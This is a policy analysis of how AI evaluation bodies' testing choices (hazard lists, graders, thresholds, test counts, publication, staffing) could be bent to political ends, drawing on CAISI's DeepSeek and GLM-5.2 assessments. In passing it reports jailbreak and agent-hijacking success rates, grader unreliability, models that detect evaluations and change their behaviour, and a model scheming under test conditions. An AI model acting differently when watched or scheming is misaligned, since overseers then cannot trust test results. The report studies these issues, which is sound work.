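# Preventing political misuse of AI evaluation bodies' judgments

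## What do AI evaluation bodies do, and where do they use judgment?

An AI evaluation body is a public or private organisation that tests AI models and issues findings about their capabilities, risks or behaviour. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with a similar body. Testers have to decide which dangers to look for, how to score the answers, what score counts as a failure and what to publish. Rules settle some of these questions, but the rest leave testers to choose between several defensible decisions. This discretion makes political misuse possible, because a government, or the testers themselves, can use or withhold a technical finding to reward or punish a developer or a viewpoint for reasons other than the risk under test.

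CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, started an argument of this kind on 30 September 2025. It had compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Most of the key findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concerned performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets round a model's refusals), the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another key finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives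 as the American ones, which is a political matter. CAISI named security and censorship together as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also grouped security with censorship.

The model developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a political hit piece. He objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, that outsiders could not rerun its private benchmarks, and that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese views, which is not a security hole. He argued that DeepSeek's real offence was releasing a free model good enough to threaten American firms. Hartford has a stake in the dispute because he publishes uncensored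 models himself. He also faulted CAISI for leaving out other open models, but that complaint is weak because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was among the four models it used. His point about bias is harder to dismiss, because a reader who sees only the headline cannot tell how much of the alarm rests on hijacked agents and how much on what a chatbot says about Chinese politics.

Those are two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, and the result can often be checked directly because an exploit either runs or doesn't. A content test measures what a model says, such as whether its answers repeat a state's claims, and somebody must first decide what a good answer would be. CAISI's content test used 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption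 Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates behind the ratio for V3.1, one of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1's answers matched party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for American models. Such results can fairly be described as either "four times as many" or "a few percentage points more in English".

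Safeguard tests, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, fall somewhere in between. The output is text, but testers judge it by the harm it could help someone do, regardless of any opinion it expresses.

### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose head is also CAISI's acting director. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that it is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's allocation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for this year, including half of a two-year government loan. No statute sets out its duties, and neither developers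 nor other agencies are legally obliged to listen to it. Its early access to American models depends on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covered in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Those agreements build on earlier ones, which the parties had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

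According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It should also look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, which partly explains why CAISI looked for Chinese bias and not American bias. Its other duties are to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international standards. So the same office assesses foreign models and promotes their American competitors. This gives outsiders a reason to check its measurements, though it doesn't mean the measurements are wrong.

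UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its two directors in late 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI lists £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and DSIT reports that it has tested more than 30 advanced models. But it has no more power than CAISI to compel companies, which share their models with it out of goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

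The EU AI Office has powers that the British and American bodies lack. It is part of the European Commission, draws on the Commission's budget, and works under the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to do so, require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. But legal powers don't always come with control over how tests are designed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and gave the EU AI Office as its example of a body that ran tests others had designed.

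Private evaluators work under contract or by invitation, are funded by fees or grants, and have no power to compel developers to cooperate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what is published and how people interpret it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, and disputes over publication followed almost immediately. Several American states have begun to license private evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs) or to require outside audits.

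### One model, step by step

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published a full account, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July.

The testers first had to choose which hazards to test for, a step that involves no measurement. They covered general ability, hacking, agents' resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. They did not test for help with chemical weapons, which the mandate names, or run the content test they had used on DeepSeek. In late 2025, CAISI had run a version of that test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI gave no reason for leaving the test out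 this time, though there may be an ordinary one.

Choosing which model to evaluate was easier than choosing what to compare it with, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of one set of difficult hacking puzzles, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 66%. GLM-5.2's score therefore looks strong compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro's but poor compared with Mythos Preview's.

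CAISI didn't need anyone's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Testers need the developer's help to see everything a closed model can do, and CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions without the system-level safeguards that public users get. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the American models, with their filters, but ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as it would run on a user's own machine. This comparison is realistic, but it probably also widens the gap between the American models' safeguard results and GLM-5.2's.

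CAISI then had to choose the prompts and the scoring guide. It wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and gave each a plainly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits without the overtly malicious framing. A tester who ran only one set would have reported either decent safeguards or none, depending on which set they chose. Adan and colleagues call control over this part of the work "framework authority". It covers deciding what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. They distinguish it from the lesser role of contributing tasks or data to a framework that someone else has set.

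Grading usually involves judgment. AI graders decided whether each answer was "fully compliant", and a second score recorded how many relevant keywords it contained. The two scores can diverge, and on the cyber requests, the most effective jailbreak tended to leave GLM-5.2's answers with less useful detail. The biology test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could count against a model as heavily as a correct one. Evaluators also have to judge how large a budget to give the model. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on its main exploit test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

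To get one figure out of many benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then finds the values that best fit the whole grid of results. On the scale it uses for GLM-5.2, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. The fitting is arithmetic, but people choose what goes into the grid, and that choice can change the estimates a lot. For example, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 tied at about 91% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

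The same thing happened on a larger scale with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's own suite, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand, so it couldn't have picked tests after seeing the scores, but the suite may still have been the wrong one. Some of the benchmarks are private so that developers can't train models on the questions, but this also means that outsiders can't check them, as Hartford complained. Outsiders can, however, compare CAISI's results with those of a second laboratory. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model about four months older. Such similar results from two governments' testers are decent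 evidence that the cyber result is not an artefact of American politics.

An evaluation body might then compare the score with a threshold, the score at which a finding changes category, such as from acceptable to unsafe. CAISI set no threshold for GLM-5.2. It compared the model with other models and called its safeguards and security "mixed". Anyone who wanted a verdict of "unsafe" would have had to choose a threshold themselves, and the data would support more than one. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals. An evaluator who treats that as decisive will fail every sufficiently capable open model, however well it refuses, while one who asks how much the release adds to what attackers could already get may pass the same model.

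CAISI's written report puts its "Results", its "Overall Assessment" and the developer's own claims in separate rows, so readers can distinguish measurement from interpretation. It qualifies conclusions with "probably" where needed, and some of them favour the Chinese company: GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack than the other open-weight models in the test. Two months earlier, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Such findings count against the idea that CAISI just reports whatever suits American industry, but they don't settle what happened in September 2025, when the framing was much more pointed.

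Last, someone decides whether to act on the report. CAISI recommended no action on GLM-5.2 and had no power to take any. Governments can also impose sanctions that don't depend on an evaluator's findings. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Better testing procedures would not have affected that decision. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can both make the finding and impose the penalty, so a bad judgment during testing can lead much more directly to a penalty.

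### Why rules cannot remove the discretion

The science is too young for evaluators to settle many of these choices in advance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), starts from the observation that methods vary considerably between fields. Even accuracy has two meanings. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST separates a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its estimated score on the wider population of similar questions. The first is a count, but the second depends on a statistical model that somebody has to choose. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect evaluations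 and adjust their behaviour, so testers must also judge whether users will get the behaviour seen in the test.

New dangers also keep appearing. Kalkar and colleagues list AI agents hacking into government data among the incidents of recent months, and a list of hazards fixed in 2023 would probably have been little help in testing for that. In December 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone in doing harm. A body that could test only for the dangers named in its founding rules would be hard to misuse, but it would also clear models that are dangerous in other ways.

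Even perfect tests would leave the difficulty of deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose a test showed conclusively that a model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try, how much harm a success would cause, who would bear that harm, and how much the model benefits everyone else. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that private verifiers should apply criteria set by lawmakers rather than decide for themselves which risks warrant intervention. This leaves the decision to people whom voters can remove, but who also have the most to gain from distorting it.

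## How can a technical verdict be turned to political ends?

An official who wants to use an evaluation body to punish a developer or protect a favoured one can get the desired verdict from honest measurements by choosing the hazards, the graders, the threshold or the date of publication. The table lists nine ways of doing this, who could use them and what evidence they would leave.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | How it spares a favourite | Trace |
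|---|---|---|---|
| Widening "safety" to cover disfavoured content | Whoever writes the mandate or list of hazards | Drop a hazard the favourite handles badly | Successive versions of the mandate |
| Testing one developer more often | Whoever picks models and sets test budgets | Test rarely, or allow retries | Number of tests and attempts per developer |
| Slanted prompts or scoring guide | Technical staff and contractors | Easy prompts, forgiving graders | The prompts and guide, if outsiders can see them |
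| Moving the threshold after seeing scores | Senior officials, lawmakers | Tolerate more failures | Dates of thresholds and scores |
| Delay | Anyone who must sign off | Jump the queue | Waiting times per developer |
| Selective publication | Agency heads, or developers with a veto | Publish only passes | Gap between tests run and tests published |
| Replacing staff | Whoever appoints and dismisses | Appoint the favourite's allies | Personnel records, later shifts in findings |
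| Using a finding as a pretext | Any official with power to impose sanctions | Ignore an equally bad finding | Unequal penalties for similar findings |
| Informal pressure | Any official with an unused power | Private assurances | Messages and memories, often nothing else |

### Changing what counts as a failure

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the meaning of "safety" could widen. A government first asks developers to show that their models won't help build a cyber weapon, which few people would oppose. A later administration changes the request to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". It already has the staff, the access and the power to hold up a release, so the new request takes little extra effort. Either side could do this. One government might add misinformation or hate speech to the list of hazards, and its successor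 might add "woke" answers.

Loesel, an analyst at a free-market think tank, cites China as a warning. Beijing began registering algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Loesel argues that regulators gradually turned a light registration scheme into a licence that depended on ideology. But according to Ball and Hackemann's *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), the 2023 rules already required AI output to reflect "socialist core values". For generative AI, then, China is better evidence of a content rule working as intended than of a narrow security check becoming political over time.

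A government can also narrow the definition of "safety". Gregory argues in *From oversight to coercion* that the Trump administration's 2025 order against "woke AI" left companies free to build what they liked but made ethical safeguards politically harder to keep. He thinks "safety" has shifted from protecting the public towards making systems controllable by the state. Supporters of the order would say it removed someone else's politics from the definition, and test scores can't settle that disagreement.

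Testers can also build a view into the scoring, where it is less visible. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight commonly used automated graders on identical answers from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Each model had answered 520 harmful requests, each carrying a jailbreak. Depending on the grader, a model's failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated Llama-2 worse, at 4.4% against 1.9%, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another rated Llama-3 worse, at 7.7% against 3.5%. A human annotator found 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

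The grader that favoured Llama-3 missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that a human had labelled as failures, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The grader that favoured Llama-2 erred mostly by flagging refusals, often because they mentioned bombs. A tester could therefore have made either model look worse by choosing a respectable, off-the-shelf grader. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point and may contain errors.

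A skewed grader is weak evidence of bad intent, however. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures). Only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, while many of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left it to the grader. Graders can also be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges, tested on 6,442 human-verified samples, were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Wan's best grader agreed closely with the human labels, so quality evidently depends a lot on the grader and the attack. Anyone investigating a slanted result should first ask whether the testers inherited the slant.

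### Testing one developer harder

Suppose a model is safe, but each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance that the model fails at least one of 20 tests is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing any one test by mistake, and the tests are independent, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% with 20 tests and 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14% with three. An evaluation body that gives one developer 20 tests and its rival three will therefore report a failure for the first far more often, even if the two models are equally safe and every tester is honest. Real tests overlap, so they tend to raise false alarms together, and the true figure for 20 would probably be lower than 64%. A report that a model "failed a safety test" also sounds more alarming if it omits that the model took 20 tests, of which a safe model would fail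 one on average by chance.

Unequal effort within a single test has the same effect. If a model complies with each harmful request on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries each request once will get it to comply with about 1% of them, while a tester who tries each one 50 times will get it to comply at least once with about 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) likens this mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Both numbers may be accurate, but comparing them is not a valid way to judge which treatment is better.

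Evaluators have good reasons to test some developers more than others. A model that can find software flaws deserves more scrutiny than one that can't, and evaluators may return to a developer whose last model did badly. So comparing the number of tests each developer faces proves little unless their models have similar abilities and are released on similar terms.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose two models fail 4% and 6% of prompts. Both pass if the threshold for "unsafe" is 7%, only the second fails if it is 5%, and both fail if it is 3%. An official who has seen the scores can therefore set the threshold to choose whose model is labeled unsafe, and 5% sounds as principled as 7%. If each model had faced 520 prompts, they would have failed about 21 and 31, a gap that sampling variation could produce between equally safe models.

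The score itself can also depend on a threshold. One of Wan's graders marked answers from 1 to 5. Counting every mark of 3 or more as a failure gave a failure rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The choice of grader can change the verdict too. In *MUSE* (2026), two automated graders marked the same 190 responses, and one counted 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request while the other counted 4.7%. Only the first result would have exceeded a 5% threshold.

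*MUSE* rejected the grader with the higher count partly for the sound reason that the same model was also carrying out the attacks and was among those under test. Almost any change of grader or threshold can be defended in this way, sometimes correctly, so the best evidence is the order of events. A threshold dated before the scores is hard to explain as a reaction to them.

### Delay, silence and staffing

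Officials can hurt a developer by delaying a verdict. A company waiting to launch loses revenue every week, and it has nothing to appeal while officials say they need more tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that an AI regulator could punish disfavoured companies, just as a drug regulator could order extra reviews for political reasons. President Trump's June 2026 executive order gives the government 30 days' access to certain models before their developers share them with "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no deadline for everyone else to get them. A political delay is hard to tell from one caused by a staff shortage or a worrying result unless someone records how long each developer waits.

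An agency can mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. Suppose two developers each take ten tests and fail two. If the agency publishes only the first developer's failures and the second's passes, the second will look better even though both failed the same number of tests. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Such a ban would slant the record if it exempted foreign models, whereas a ban without exceptions would hide good and bad results alike.

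Secrecy about the rules makes such a slant harder to find. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the government's testing framework covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

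Replacing staff works more slowly but may last longer. A minister who appoints testers with sympathetic views doesn't have to instruct them. Leaving the top job vacant can also help, because an acting head is usually easy to remove and has reason not to offend. CAISI has only an acting director, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a request for its officials to report informally to a White House office. Both facts could have ordinary explanations, so a suspicion of political staffing needs more evidence, such as a change in findings that isn't explained by a change in the models.

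### Using the verdict, or only the threat of one

An accurate finding can still serve as a pretext for a sanction if the official would not have imposed the same sanction on another developer with the same result. Many results can be read in more than one way, which Leicht calls the "rabbit-duck problem" in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. When testers report that a model schemed under certain conditions, worried readers notice the scheming, while sceptics notice that the testers set up the conditions. An official can therefore cite the same report to block a model or to release it.

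Sometimes a government acts without a written evaluation. The Cato Institute complains that the government justified its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and gave no account of an expert evaluation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate but argues that the administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to trust it. Without a written finding, outsiders can't compare the penalty with the risk, so they tend to judge the decision by what they already think of the government.

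Informal pressure doesn't require a sanction. If an official who could restrict exports or cancel a contract asks a developer for a favour, the developer may agree because it knows about that power, and a court then has no order to review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns that a government could write its demands into contracts, since many leading developers sell to it. Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress sees the earlier controls as an implicit threat. OpenAI's compliance is consistent with that reading, but the company may instead have shared the government's worries. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

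### Clearing or sparing a favourite

Repeated testing can make a dangerous model appear safe, as well as the reverse. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of failing a test. If the developer can submit ten variants and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, assuming the results are independent. With 27 variants, it is about 94%. Variants of one model would probably fail together more often than independence implies, which would lower these figures, but extra attempts would still raise the chance of a pass.

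The number 27 comes from a real case, though not one about safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, let a few developers test many private variants and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that had complained about the treatment of its own model, but it is a statistical fact that reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result. The paper suggests that the problems may have built up gradually as the organisers made one concession after another to large developers, which would mean that this kind of favouritism can arise without a political plan.

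A government can also use access to favour a party or company. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holds back a model that competes with one from a company the president's family has invested in. A Democratic administration could favour its own side in the same way. The executive order sets no criteria for choosing partners, so a biased selection would break no written rule. Just Security adds that leading developers may like this arrangement because it can keep smaller competitors out.

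Even strict tests applied equally to every company can help incumbents. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* points out that startups find the costs of government approval harder to bear than Anthropic or OpenAI do. A certificate may also give the public a false sense of security. Leaving evaluation to developers is risky too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but a developer that picks its assessor can easily avoid a strict one.

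Undeserved passes are probably harder to discover than undeserved failures. A developer whose model fails has lawyers, engineers who can rerun the test, and a strong reason to complain. People put at risk by a wrongly cleared model usually don't know it was tested.

### Orders, convictions and guesses

A distorted verdict may come from an order, from the evaluators' own convictions, or from a developer guessing what the tester wants. Orders are the easiest to prove, because the person who receives one can keep the message.

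Bias is harder to detect when it comes from the testers' own convictions. Testers who share an outlook can write slanted prompts in good faith without any of their colleagues noticing. Leicht points out that many evaluation organisations share funders with groups that lobby for policies built around evaluations, which gives critics reason to suspect the organisations' findings. He also thinks the whole field rewards frightening results, because they attract the press and suit developers, since a dangerous capability is also an impressive one. This creates a bias towards alarm, which need not favour any political party. Ignorance can also distort judgments. Wan's team noticed that an annotator who could tell whether code would work might accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

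Guesses by developers may be the hardest to trace, because the model changes before anyone tests it. The theory of anticipatory compliance starts from a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that some contested content will get a model blocked, *L* the loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of removing the content. A developer that cares only about money will remove it whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*.

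If a blocked launch would cost a developer $100 million and the chance of a block is 2%, the expected loss is $2 million. Removing the content that risks a block costs $500,000, so the developer removes it, even though the government would have done nothing in 98 cases out of 100. Vague standards make this worse because they create a small chance of a block for a wide range of answers, and the users who lose those answers have no say in the decision.

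A Cato Institute commentary on a draft federal AI bill argues that "voluntary" government standards, high compliance costs and auditors with reason to be aggressive could also lead developers to narrow the lawful speech they treat as safe. It doesn't describe the bill as a major new threat to speech, however. Gregory describes the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. A safeguard that the government dislikes may survive if every developer keeps it, but each fears that a rival will drop it and win the contracts, so they all drop it. This outcome isn't inevitable. In Gregory's own example, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and accepted the consequences.

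Ball and Hackemann add a geographical version, "preemptive obedience". A developer might find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere than to maintain a separate model for each market, and that country would then set limits for everyone. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence that it has happened. Their precedent is Google's agreement to censor search results to enter China, but Google censored a separate Chinese site and left its main one alone.

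Evaluators can't tell from an answer's content which of these causes produced it. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that even Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because Beijing has shaped so much of the available text. This can happen without anyone at those companies giving an order or trying to please a tester.

### Are the tools of AI safety also a censor's tools?

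Ball, a machine-learning researcher, and Hackemann, a political scientist, make the broadest case for worry. Their paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026). It concerns alignment, the methods developers use to make a model behave according to chosen intentions and values. These methods work for any values, so whoever chooses the values decides whether the result is protection or censorship. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

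They then describe the stages at which a developer can shape a model. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. But this requires enormous resources. Training a finished model on people's preferences or on written guidelines takes fewer resources and has lasting effects, though users can sometimes get round it. Hidden instructions and output filters take few resources and work instantly, but their effect is superficial. They give an example of each from China or from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok changed its tone after Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked.

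China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts for refusal concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. A Western safeguard test also consists of a list of forbidden requests, a grader and a pass rate, so the same software would work if someone replaced questions about nerve agents with questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

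The technical claim is right, at least for tests of refusals and content, but it is much weaker for capability tests. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't measure anything useful to a censor, although an official could still use the result as a pretext.

It is less clear how much safety research adds to a censor's power. Governments can ban foreign models outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and some of the Chinese filtering they describe relies on keyword lists, which are far older than alignment research. ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* reports that AI now performs much of China's online censorship. That shows AI is useful to censors, but a system that removes people's posts is different from a safeguard on what a chatbot will say. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes "threshold whiplash", in which governments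 such as China's tighten their controls and then abruptly loosen them, so better tools have evidently not given them steady control.

Ball and Hackemann partly accept the reply that courts and constitutions protect democracies. But they add that this protection depends on governments being willing and able to enforce the law, and that American free-speech law may even protect a private company that slants its own model. They also list preventing hate speech and misinformation among the aims people generally recognise as good. This is a difficulty because many conservatives think political censorship begins with those two categories, and Ball and Hackemann themselves concede that societies draw the line around hate speech differently.

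They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would help criminals and have already been linked to suicides. They ask for more openness, more competition between models, and standard benchmarks for political bias and suppressed information. These benchmarks would also be content tests, so they could be misused in the same way.

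## Has political pressure already reached AI evaluation bodies?

Political pressure has reached CAISI. The White House appears to have intervened in who runs it, what it publishes and whom its senior officials answer to. The evidence that anyone has altered a test result is far weaker. Some of these events are documented, meaning an official text, a named official or the company concerned confirms them. Others are only reported by journalists citing unnamed sources. Most claims about motive are inferred from timing and circumstance.

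### Fears about speech, 2024 and 2025

Before the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, conservatives were already warning that government AI work could lead to censorship. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Hageman cites a February 2024 report by the House subcommittee on which she sat as a Republican. In it, the subcommittee objected that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had given university and non-profit teams multimillion-dollar grants to build AI tools for censoring online speech. A second report, "Censorship's Next Frontier", followed in December 2024. The NSF grants paid for research tools and were separate from the AI Safety Institute's model testing, which took place in a different agency.

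Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the accusation more closely to the institute when he renamed it in June 2025, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The quote includes no example of a model or developer that the institute had censored. CAISI's disputed content test of DeepSeek came three months after the renaming, under Lutnick.

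After the renaming, the Senate Commerce Committee urged Congress to adopt guardrails that would stop CAISI from curtailing speech, and to do so before considering any new federal AI regulation. A Republican administration was by then running CAISI, so the proposal would have restrained the committee's own side as well. The fear that the institute might police speech is well documented, but these statements are weak evidence that it had already done so.

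Britain changed the scope of its AI institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech but on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The motive for the change is not documented. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and some observers inferred that ministers wanted to please the new American president. Kyle presented the change as a logical next step.

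The narrower scope keeps UK AISI away from tests that require someone to decide which opinions are acceptable. But it has a drawback, because "bias" also covers measurable harms, such as a model ranking equally qualified job applicants differently by race. A minister made the change by announcement, and a later minister could reverse it the same way.

### Three heads in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays anonymous sources from the Washington Post. The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted after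 realising he had worked there.

Commerce gave Mitchell a milder account. It said it had chosen someone else while Burns was still onboarding and had decided to "move in a different direction", and it thanked him for his willingness to serve. Commerce's replacement of Burns within days is documented, but the reason is only reported.

If the published accounts are right, Burns was removed because of his connection with Anthropic, a disfavoured company, which is a worrying reason to remove the head of a testing body. The accounts include no objection to his having also worked at OpenAI. There is a reasonable case for keeping a recent Anthropic employee out of the job, since the director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and may have friends or shares there. But a government would normally deal with that before appointing someone, by asking them to sell shares or stay out of certain decisions.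 Removing a director over such a connection would also discourage other specialists, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

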